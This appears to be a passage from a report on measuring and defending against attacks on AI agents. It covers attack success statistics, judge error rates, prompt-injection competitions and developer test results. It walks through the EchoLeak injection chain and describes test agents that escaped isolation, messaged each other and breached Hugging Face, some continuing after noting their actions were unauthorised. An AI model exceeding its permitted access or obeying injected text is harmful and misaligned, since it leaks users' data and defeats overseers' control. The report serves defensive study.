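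Real results lie between these extremes. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment that gave a small Qwen model 400 harmful requests, each in 100 altered versions, and collected 300 answers per version. The model was much more susceptible to some requests than to others. Chouldechova and colleagues found in experiments on Llama 2 that making the output more random barely changed the average success rate on a single try, except at the highest settings. But it gave many requests that had almost never worked a small chance of success, so far more of them succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

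Repeating the same test can also add nothing. If the firm turns off the model's randomness and sends one email 300 times, it will get nearly the same answer each time, which is little better than testing the email once. With randomness on, 300 tries give a good estimate for that email but little information about others. The 1% bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test.

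A real attacker learns from each refusal rather than drawing attacks at random, so his later tries may be more likely to work than his early ones. He may also have fewer tries than the test allows for, if the firm blocks his address after the third suspicious email. If the agent has memory, text from one attempt may still be there during the next. Resetting the agent between attempts makes them more independent, but the test then misses attacks that build up over several conversations.

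### How often automated judges are wrong

Large tests usually rely on a model judge for harms that leave no trace in a database. Microsoft has compared PyRIT's judges with several hundred human decisions. The table shows three configurations from Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics*, all using GPT-4o. Precision is the share of reported successes that people agreed with, and recall is the share of real successes that the judge found.

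| What the judge does | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a success | 83% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Asks whether the answer achieved the attacker's goal | 81% | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Asks the same, in another configuration | 74% | 0.87 | 0.55 |

The judge that only looks for refusals misses few successes, but about a quarter of the successes it reports are false. The other two judges report fewer false successes but miss 30% and 45% of the real ones. If the firm used a judge with 70% recall and saw no successes in 300 tries, the upper limit on the true rate would be about 1.4%, instead of the 1% calculated earlier.

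*MultiBreak* (2026) found a similar trade-off in scoring attacks that run over several messages. Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, while GPT-4.1-mini raised fewer false alarms but agreed less often with people.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. The study attacked four open-weight models with five methods and collected 6,642 human labels for the answers. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four published judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another.

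Those figures don't apply to a whole test run, because the researchers labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge gets right. But the difficult answers are also the ones that decide an attack success rate. Using several judges didn't solve the problem, because sometimes they all made the same mistake.

A judge's errors matter more as the number of tries grows. In *Escaping Alignment*, two judges scored the same 12 million answers. One reported success in 4.4% and the other in 0.3%, and both reported success in only 0.12%. For the 20 requests that were hardest to jailbreak, the first judge flagged about 1.4% of the answers as successes, and almost all of those were false. If errors at that rate were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have about a 76% chance of appearing to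 fail at least once in 100 tries.

False alarms can change which attack looks best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* examined Best-of-N, a method that sends up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each goal. A tool that stops at the first reported success may stop at a false alarm and never find a real success.

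A judge can also make two equally safe systems look different. Chouldechova and colleagues express this as a formula:

measured rate = recall × true rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − true rate)

A judge's false-alarm rate is the share of failed attacks that it reports as successes. In one example, attacks succeed half the time on both of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. On the first system, it catches 90% of successes and has a 30% false-alarm rate, which gives a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and has a 16% false-alarm rate, which gives a measured rate of 46%, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors.

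The appliance firm can estimate these error rates by having people label a random sample of its results, including ones the judge didn't flag. If the judge catches 90% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 5% of failed ones, a measured success rate of 10% means a true rate of about 6%. The firm should repeat the labelling when it changes its model or adds a new kind of attack, because both can change the judge's error rates.

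### Comparison with penetration testing

A finding from an attack simulation may take many attempts to reproduce, whereas a developer can usually reproduce a break-in to a web shop by following the penetration tester's written steps. If a hostile email worked in 7 of 50 tries, a developer who sends it ten times has about a 22% chance of seeing no successes (0.86^10) and might wrongly close the report. A useful report therefore includes the model version, the settings and the number of tries as well as the text of the attack. Even with these details, the developer may be unable to reproduce the finding if the model runs behind an API and its maker has since replaced it.

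It is also harder to identify the faulty component. A penetration tester can often point to a faulty login page or an outdated library. When an attacker's email gets the appliance firm's agent to issue a refund, the firm could retrain the model, rewrite its standing instructions, filter incoming mail or limit the refund tool. Any of these might stop that attack, so a successful fix doesn't prove where the fault was.

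Retesting an agent also takes longer than retesting ordinary software. After a developer fixes a faulty database query, repeating the original attack will usually show whether the fix works. If a change to an agent's instructions cuts an attack's success rate from 20% to 10%, the firm needs about 200 tries on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level. It then has to test rewordings of the attack, since the new instructions may stop only the original.

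The contrast is smaller when the firm only wants to know whether something can happen. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude this use from their criticism, because one improper refund on the test system is enough to show that it can. Penetration tests have limits too, since some software flaws appear only when two events happen at the same moment, and a test that finds nothing doesn't prove that a network is secure. But penetration testers rarely have to estimate how often a break-in would work. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), from Microsoft's testers, gives the need to estimate how often an attack works as one reason to automate attacks on AI systems.

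Some fixes to an agent are as easy to retest as ordinary code. If the firm programs its order server to reject any refund above £20, a tester can send the server a request for £21 without involving the model. If the server enforces the limit correctly, no email can make the agent issue a larger refund in a single request, however it is worded. The tester would still have to check whether the agent could issue several smaller ones.

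## What simulated attacks have found

Most published attack simulations on agents test prompt injection, the danger the appliance firm faces when its agent reads a customer's email. The attacks' success rates range from zero to nearly 100%. Much of this variation comes from who wrote the attacks and how many tries they had.

### Old and new attacks on the same agent

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a test of an agent that ran on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test used AgentDojo, which simulates an office, a Slack account, a travel agency and a bank. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the upgraded model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. The strongest attack supplied with AgentDojo succeeded in only 11% of cases.

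The institute's staff, working with testers from the UK AI Security Institute, then wrote new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on a random selection of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest succeeded in 81% of cases. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker may not need to know much about the target system.

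The institute also tried five harmful tasks 25 times each. The average success rate was 57% on a single try and 80% over 25 tries. If every case had the same 57% chance on each independent try, at least one of 25 tries would almost certainly succeed, so the attacks must have failed nearly every time in some cases. The averages also combine tasks that differ greatly in harm. One was to send a harmless email to a stranger. Another was to steal the user's largest files, delete them and demand a ransom, which worked much less often.

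Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, so the 81% doesn't measure how current models perform. The jump from 11% to 81% is still instructive because both tests used the same agent.

### Two public competitions

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in a competition run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for their developers. Sponsors included the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and prizes totaled $171,800. The models worked as agents in 44 simulated settings, and an attack succeeded if it made the agent break a stated rule, for instance by disclosing another patient's medical records. Automated judges scored the attempts, and human experts reviewed appeals.

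*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempted attacks, of which more than 62,000, or about 3.4%, succeeded. Participants repeatedly succeeded against every model. The published average success rate of 12.7% is the number of successes divided by the number of user sessions, and a session can presumably contain several attempts. By that measure, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, and attacks typed directly to the agent 5.7%. The 27.1% figure is more relevant to the appliance firm, whose agent receives customers' emails as tool results.

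The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the competition. A single query succeeded for 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model. With ten queries, the figure approached 100% for most models. This is a harsh test because every attack had already worked on at least one model.

A later competition tested 13 models against indirect attacks only. In most of its 41 scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent also hid it from the user in its final reply. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Again, every model was successfully attacked at least once, as CAISI's *Insights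 into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* emphasises. But attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results, while attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 37.

About 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the later competition, nearly the same share as in 2025. The competitions had different rules, so the similar rates don't show that agents failed to improve. The later rules were stricter for attackers, who had to conceal the attack and had only one turn. But attackers also had more information, because they could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action to aim for. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks, not as a forecast for agents in use.

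Gray Swan relaunched its red teaming contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, according to Kahn's *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (2026).

### Adaptive attacks on published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attackers who adapt to each defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences had been reported to keep attackers' success rates near zero. Some add instructions to the prompt, some train the model on known attacks, and others filter inputs and outputs or use a check that is supposedly hidden from the attacker.

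The researchers revised their attacks in response to each result, using automated methods and a competition with more than 500 participants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Against one defence that had let through 2% of AgentDojo's standard attacks, the adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time. The most resistant of the four filters failed 71% of the time. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

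These conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers didn't limit their computing budget, and when they attacked a filter they could see its confidence score for whether an input was malicious. A fraudster who emails the appliance firm sees only whether he gets a refund. But if the firm's filter is publicly available, he can download a copy and practise on it. Nasr and colleagues think filters are worth having because they stop unsophisticated attacks, but shouldn't be relied on to stop a determined attacker.

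All 12 defences try to stop the model from following hostile text or to detect that it has done so. None limits what an agent's tools are allowed to do, so the results aren't evidence against that kind of defence.

The results are evidence against relying on fixed test sets. A low attack success rate on a fixed set shows that the system resists the attacks in the set, which its developers may have used in training. It is weak evidence that the system would resist an attacker who changes the attack after it fails. A high rate is more informative, because a system that is vulnerable to old, published attacks is unsafe. Fixed sets are therefore useful for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old weakness.

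Fixed sets of attacks also become less informative over time. When the 4,700 attacks from the 2025 competition were new, they broke most models within ten queries. By mid-2026 Anthropic had stopped reporting results on that benchmark because several generations of Claude models had scored at or near the maximum. Those scores don't show whether the models had become much more secure or had become good at recognising this set of attacks.

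### Developers' results in 2026

Anthropic replaced the old benchmark with one that Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes and several developers, including Anthropic. It has 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks that were chosen because they worked on several models. The system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026), Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, gives results for Anthropic's models and its competitors'. The table shows how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeded.

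| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

These figures are comparable because every model faced the same attacks with the same number of tries. The one difference was that Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so any effect would have favoured the competitors. However, Anthropic published the comparison itself, and its own models came out best. It also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro but warns against comparing that result, because participants in the competition that supplied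 the attacks had developed attacks directly against that model.

On a single try, the attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol. If the tries against Sol had been independent and equally likely to succeed, at least one of 15 tries would have succeeded about 38% of the time. The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that the successes were concentrated in the scenarios where Sol was weakest.

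Comparing figures from different tests is much riskier. Claude Opus 4.5 has three published success rates for a single attack attempt. Participants in the later competition succeeded in 0.5% of their attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of attacks that had worked on at least one model, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a rate of 4.7% in a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, rising to 63% with 100 attempts. Comparing that 63% with the 2.0% for Opus 5 would greatly exaggerate the progress between the two models.

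Anthropic also ran tests with attackers that refine their attacks. It used Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan, for coding and computer use (clicking and typing on a screen), and professional testers for web browsing. Each cell in the next table shows the share of attempts that succeeded, with the number of scenarios with at least one success in brackets. All the models used extended thinking, meaning they reasoned at length before acting.

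| Setting | Tries per scenario | Opus 4.8, no added safeguards | Opus 5, no added safeguards | Opus 5, added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.18% (4 of 40) |
| Computer use | 200 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.25% (1 of 14) |
| Browsing | 10 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 0% (0 of 129) |

The added safeguards check incoming data for injected instructions before the model acts on them. In the browsing test, a second classifier also blocked tool calls that looked dangerous.

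The coding result probably overstates how well Opus 5 resists attacks, because Anthropic optimised the attacker against earlier models rather than Opus 5 itself. In the computer-use test, the attacker was optimised directly on the test scenarios. Its average success rate against Opus 5 was 0.54%, but all of its successes came in one scenario, where about 15 of the 200 attempts worked. An attacker who found that scenario would succeed about once in 13 tries.

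### Whether any agent is immune

The lack of successful attacks in 129 browsing scenarios is too little evidence for the headline it led to, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. At 95% confidence, the true share of similar scenarios in which at least one of ten tries would succeed could still be as high as about 2.3%. More tries per scenario might also have found a successful attack, as might kinds of attack that the professional testers didn't think of.

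The zero also depends on the safeguards in Anthropic's product, not just on the model. Claude Mythos 5 scored zero with the same safeguards, but attackers broke it in 71 of the 129 scenarios without them. A firm that builds its own agent on one of these models may not get those safeguards. When Anthropic published the card, it was still setting up the bug bounty in which outsiders attack the new model directly.

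None of the developers' tests shows that a model is immune. According to The Decoder, OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Cross (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* that OpenAI scored GPT-6 Sol at 99.99% against direct attacks and 97.13% against indirect ones in October 2026. The scores are second-hand, and they can't go in the table above without the same attacks and number of tries. If they are accurate, nearly 3% of indirect attacks succeeded.

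### Tests by outsiders

*INFUSE* (2026), an academic study, tested models from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5.4 on 40 tasks without added defences. On average, a model judge counted 19.6% of the attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%. These averages include several old and small models, so they show how exposed a typical mix of deployed models might be, not how the newest ones perform. Agents also completed fewer of their ordinary tasks under attack. With GPT-4o-mini, the share the judge considered complete fell from 77.5% to 62.6%.

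Gray Swan launched a public tracker of model safety in late 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports how often prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks. The rate was lowest for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at 2.3%, and slightly higher for Anthropic's models. It was highest for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 94.3%. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

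Argon's 2.3% and the 2.0% for Opus 5 in Anthropic's system card are based on the same number of tries, but they don't show which model is safer unless both tests used the same set of attacks, which Gray Swan renews. Within the tracker, the gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is far too large to dismiss. That gap matters to the appliance firm because its main model is open-weight, and open-weight models generally did worse.

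Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings. But it isn't fully independent, since developers sponsor its competitions and Anthropic uses its attack tool. It also developed 12 new safety benchmarks with Nvidia, though the tracker still ranked Nvidia's model last on prompt injection.

When the testing company Promptfoo evaluated GPT-5.2, the jailbreak success rate rose from 4.3% at baseline to 78.5% when the attacker could continue the conversation over several messages, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure.

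### The testers' effort and the system's security

These rates may reflect the attackers' skill more than the agents' security. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the same in the tests that produced the 11% and 81% rates, and a developer could report a low rate by hiring unimaginative testers. Nasr and colleagues partly concede this. They chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they warn readers not to rank the 12 defences by the results.

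A weak attacker is a much smaller problem when every system faces the same attacker with the same budget. Any weakness then applies equally to all of them, so a gap like the one between 2.0% for Opus 5 and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna must come largely from differences between the systems.

Dziemian and colleagues checked whether uneven effort explained the differences in attack success rates between models in their competition. Participants saw the models under random names, so they couldn't target a particular company. Most models had 130 to 160 attackers, and models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher success rates. The number of attempts did vary (about 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5 and about 19,600 on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example), and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence.

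The researchers also ran the same 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most resistant, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most vulnerable by a wide margin, did better this time (45%) than Nova 1 Premier (51%) and Qwen3 VL (53%).

Testing models on the same set of attacks can still be unfair, depending on which models the attacks were collected from. None of the attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but the 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. A tester who collected attacks only from weak models might therefore conclude that the strongest models were immune. The fairest comparison would give each model its own attackers, with similar skill and the same number of tries.

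Even then, the comparison only ranks the models. The appliance firm could use it to choose one, but it would still have to attack its own agent to find out how often the agent grants improper refunds.

### Whether newer models resist better

In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 resisted attacks better than Opus 4.8 in every setting. The attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro. Part of the difference arises because the set included attacks that participants had developed against the older model but none developed against the newer one. Success rates were nearly the same for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (20.8%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (20.0%).

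More capable models are not reliably more resistant to attack either. Without safeguards, the browsing attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5, a model from the same developer. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between a model's score on difficult science questions and its resistance to attack. They think the developer's training methods matter more.

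### Training on the attacks that testers find

Developers simulate attacks partly to collect examples for training models to resist them. Older evidence suggests that this training doesn't protect well against new attacks. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks better than before, but new ones succeeded against it. Three of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke relied on training against existing attacks, which didn't make them more resistant to attacks designed specifically for them.

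Nasr and colleagues point out that training on a fixed collection of attacks also failed in image recognition. Researchers there found that generating new attacks throughout training, each aimed at the model in its current state, worked better, but it protected only against the kinds of attack used.

OpenAI now does something similar with language models. Its *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before wider release. OpenAI says that human testing doesn't scale and that its latest models score too well on the common robustness tests for those tests to reveal much. This approach avoids the known fault of fixed attack sets, but a model could also learn to resist GPT-Red in particular, and only testing with a different attacker can rule that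 out.

The most encouraging result on unfamiliar cases comes from Anthropic's browsing test, where the attack success rate fell from 31.5% for Opus 4.8 to 3.70% for Opus 5. The test's scenarios never appeared in training, so the newer model hadn't just memorised them. But the two models differ in many ways, and the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on attacks that testers had found.

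The effect of adding a filter is easier to isolate, because the model stays the same. In the coding test, Anthropic's filter cut the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09%. It did little for Mythos 5, where the share fell from 0.45% to 0.41%. The number of Mythos 5 scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 8 to 11, probably by chance.

To measure the effect of retraining as cleanly, a developer would train two copies of a model that differ only in whether the training data include the attacks found so far. New attackers would get the same number of tries against each copy. None of the tests described here did this. The appliance firm could run a small version of this test when it rewrites its agent's instructions. It would use half of the successful attack emails to guide the changes and keep the other half, along with some new attacks, for the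 retest.

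## Where AI security depends on application and network security

A refund limit in the order server is ordinary code, so a developer can fix it if it fails. The appliance firm can't fix its model the same way, so it relies on conventional controls for much of its agent's security.

### Repair and containment

A developer can fix an SQL injection flaw by rewriting the query with parameters, but most websites took years to do this. David C writes that the attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on SQL and few had protected themselves. Better defaults came after a decade of breaches, and the flaw is now rare in websites. He warns of a similar wave of breaches as companies build language models into their products, but prompt injection may never have a fix like the parameterised query.

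*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* is more hopeful. Microsoft's testers think prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, a memory flaw that caused widespread problems in the early 2000s and that layered defences have since largely contained. The comparison is slightly too optimistic. As David C points out, defences against buffer overflows also separate data from instructions, for example by tagging areas of memory with their purpose, and the processor enforces those tags. Developers can tag the text in a prompt too, but nothing forces the model to follow them.

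If the appliance firm's model follows instructions in hostile emails, the firm can retrain the model or filter the emails, and either should make attacks succeed less often. It can't count on stopping every attack, because adaptive attacks have beaten most published defences of this kind. But it can limit the damage from a successful attack with permissions, human approval and blocks on outgoing connections, all of which are older than language models.

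Suppose a fraudster sends an agent 100 emails, each with a 2% chance of winning a refund of up to £500. He can expect two refunds, worth up to £1,000 in total. A filter that stops half of the successful attacks cuts this to £500, while a £20 limit per refund, enforced by the order server, cuts it to £40. If he finds wording that works every time, the £20 limit keeps the loss from 100 emails to £2,000 instead of £50,000. A limit on refunds per customer would reduce the loss further.

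David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. The rule comes from an online discussion between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022. Under this rule, an agent reading a customer's email could look up that customer's orders but nobody else's. It could request a refund, but the order server would decide by fixed rules whether to grant it.

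To limit an agent to the rights of the customer whose email it is reading, the firm has to know who wrote the email. A sender's address is easy to forge, so the customer may have to log in first. If the agent reads emails from two customers in one session, it should have only the rights that both share. If it saves a note about an email in its memory, the restriction has to apply in later sessions that use the note. Otherwise, an attacker can wait for a session in which the agent has more rights.

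Human approval has a similar weakness. An employee who approves large refunds based on the agent's summary is reading text that the fraudster may have influenced. She needs to see the order record directly from the order server.

David C also advises logging the agent's tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack and their failed calls can reveal them early. A dozen rejected refund requests within an hour are suspicious, whatever the emails contained. He says that if an organisation can't accept the risk that remains with these protections in place, the task may not suit a language model.

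### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could make Copilot leak confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The employee didn't have to click on anything. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) traces the attack through the protections that should have stopped it.

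Microsoft had a filter for injected instructions, but the email read like an ordinary business request and got through. When the employee later asked a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files, followed the email's instructions and put confidential data into a web address in its answer. A second filter should have removed the address but did not recognize its format. The employee's software loaded the address automatically. The software could contact only approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that forwarded requests to other sites, so the data reached the attacker.

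The first part of this chain, in which the model treated an email as an instruction, is specific to AI. The rest would be familiar to a web security tester. Reddy and Gujral map the steps to both OWASP's list for language models and its older list for web applications. They classify the use of the forwarding service as server-side request forgery, a flaw also found in MCP servers. If that service had blocked the request, the data would have stayed inside the company even though the model had followed the attacker's instruction.

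Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak vulnerability on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June, and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and MITRE's ATLAS already included the theft of a chat history through ChatGPT plugins in 2023, so Reddy and Gujral go too far in calling EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system.

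The proposed defences differ in strength. A model can ignore tags placed around outside text, although they are described as a hard separation. Access rules based on where a text came from, and stricter limits on which sites the software may contact, are stronger because ordinary code can enforce them.

ShadowLeak, a related flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature, shows a limit of network controls. A hostile email could make the research agent send data from a user's Gmail inbox to an attacker's website. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the request came from the servers that ran the agent, so the customer's monitoring might have recorded nothing. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and a fix followed in early August. Only the provider of a hosted agent can block such a connection, but the customer can limit which mailbox the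 agent reads and ask the provider which sites the agent can reach.

### A memory error in a model loader

In 2026, Ollama, the free software for running open-weight models, had a flaw in its file loader that was unrelated to what any model had learned. A model file in the GGUF format lists the size of each tensor, and the loader used that size without checking it. GCVE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) explains that a false size could make the server read past the end of the file's data into neighbouring memory. That memory might contain keys for online services, an agent's standing instructions or other users' conversations. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-7482* notes that the functions involved required no login.

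A scanner that looks for dangerous functions in model files would miss such a file, because the file needs no malicious code. The fix was also conventional. Version 0.17.1 compares the stated size with the real one before reading, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026). The 4 May entry listed no known exploitation. The described fix doesn't add a login, so anyone who opens Ollama to a network still has to put one in front of it.

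Dependency scanning and a closed network port would have dealt with this flaw on every machine the security team knew about. But developers often install Ollama themselves, so AI discovery may be the only way to find all the copies that need the update.

The number of exposed copies is uncertain. Cyera, the security vendor that found the flaw, estimates about 300,000 servers in *Bleeding Llama* (2026). SentinelLABS's earlier count implies at most about 24,700 on an average day. Either the number grew enormously or the two companies counted differently.

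### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit flaws in software. It had reduced their usual safeguards to measure their full abilities and relied on isolation to contain them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents reached the internet, broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and compromised servers at Hugging Face.

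The agents' machines had no direct internet access, but they could reach an internal server for software packages that was connected to the internet. The agents used this server both to reach the internet and to exchange messages. They had begun doing so in training runs, leaving the first message on 12 May and reaching the internet on 26 May.

An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on the same server in early July didn't know about the message board or what it meant. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed testing, and the agents were back online by 8 July. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alert led to the discovery of the agents' activity.

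The agents' learned behaviour also played a large part. They were looking for answers to their test tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the incident were among those 198. Some agents noted that their actions were probably unauthorised and continued anyway. Agents like these can look for a way out of their test environment when they get stuck, which ordinary software doesn't do, so they need the kind of isolation that analysts use for malware.

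Accounts of the Hugging Face breach differ on what mainly went wrong. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) stresses gaps in monitoring and governance. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company blamed alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions) as much as security.

The repair plan in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes conventional measures, such as network and access controls, tighter confinement, security testing and better alerts, as well as monitoring the models' written reasoning and changing their training. The report adds that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If that is right, running the tests without those guardrails was part of the failure.

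Outside review of this account was limited. METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, published a separate 91-page analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. That period excludes May and June, when OpenAI missed several of the warning signs described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

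The appliance firm's support agent is unlikely to break out of its test environment, but if the test copy uses the live mail server, a successful simulated attack could still email a real customer's details to a stranger.

| Case | What the model or agents did | Conventional weakness | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Followed instructions in an email | A link filter missed one format, and an approved service forwarded data | Microsoft changed the service |
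| Ollama | Nothing | The loader trusted a stated size, and the functions needed no login | Users install version 0.17.1 |
| Hugging Face | Looked for test answers outside the permitted environment and shared what they found | A shared server led to the internet, and warnings didn't reach the right people | Tighter isolation and monitoring, plus changes to training |

### Identifiers and severity scores

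Security teams track software flaws by their CVE numbers in a public catalogue and rank them by CVSS scores from 0 to 10. Neither system worked perfectly in these cases, though AI was not always the reason.

For Ollama, the main problem was the delay in publishing a CVE entry. Vendor Indusface's *Bleeding Llama (CVE-2026-7482)* says that Ollama shared its fix on 25 February and told the researcher to request a CVE identifier himself. He applied to MITRE on 2 March and got no reply, then applied to Echo, another authority, which assigned one on 28 April. The entry appeared on 4 May, 68 days after the fix. Until then, a dependency scanner that relied on CVE entries would not have flagged the old version. Cyera scored the flaw at 9.1 and OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026) lists it at 8.8, a smaller gap than for EchoLeak.

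Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, which counts as critical, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both used CVSS 3.1, and both described a leak that an attacker could cause over the network without an account or any action by the user. The standard formula gives such a flaw 3.9 points for ease of attack and adds 3.6 for a serious loss of confidential data, for a total of 7.5.

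CVSS also asks about scope, meaning whether the damage spreads from the faulty component to one under separate protection. If the scorer says it does, and adds a slight ability to alter data, the impact rises to 4.7 points and the formula multiplies the total by 1.08:

1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) = 9.3, rounded up

These answers reproduce both published scores, so the disagreement was probably about scope. The boundary between components is usually clear in a database server, but Copilot put a stranger's email and a company's files into the same prompt. It is therefore debatable whether an attack that starts in the email and ends in the files has crossed a boundary.

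EchoLeak fitted the CVE catalogue fairly well because it was a specific route by which one product leaked data, and Microsoft could close it. A model's general tendency to follow hostile text fits badly, because a CVE entry normally names the affected versions and the version that fixes the flaw. Nearly every language model has this weakness, none has a complete fix, and fine-tuned copies have no version number to match against an entry.

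The CVSS 3.1 score doesn't include a success rate either. It rates attack complexity as low or high, so it can't distinguish an email that works 2% of the time from one that works every time.

The harm also depends on the agent's tools, but this part of the problem isn't new, because CVSS already lets an organisation adjust a score to its own circumstances.

In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Microsoft's testers similarly describe conventional flaws as usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate, while harmful answers from a model often aren't. The two scores for EchoLeak suggest that flaws are harder to rate once a product contains a model, even when the harm is an ordinary data leak.

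The appliance firm could use CVE identifiers for its software and keep a separate record of attacks on its agent. Each entry in that record would include the test results, the control that limits the damage, and the date of the next test.

### A separate layer or the existing one

HiddenLayer and other specialist vendors say that older tools can't protect AI, and they sell the alternative. Palo Alto Networks, which sells firewalls as well as AI security, can profit whichever way its customers organise the work. These vendors' opinions are therefore weaker evidence than those of people with no product to sell.

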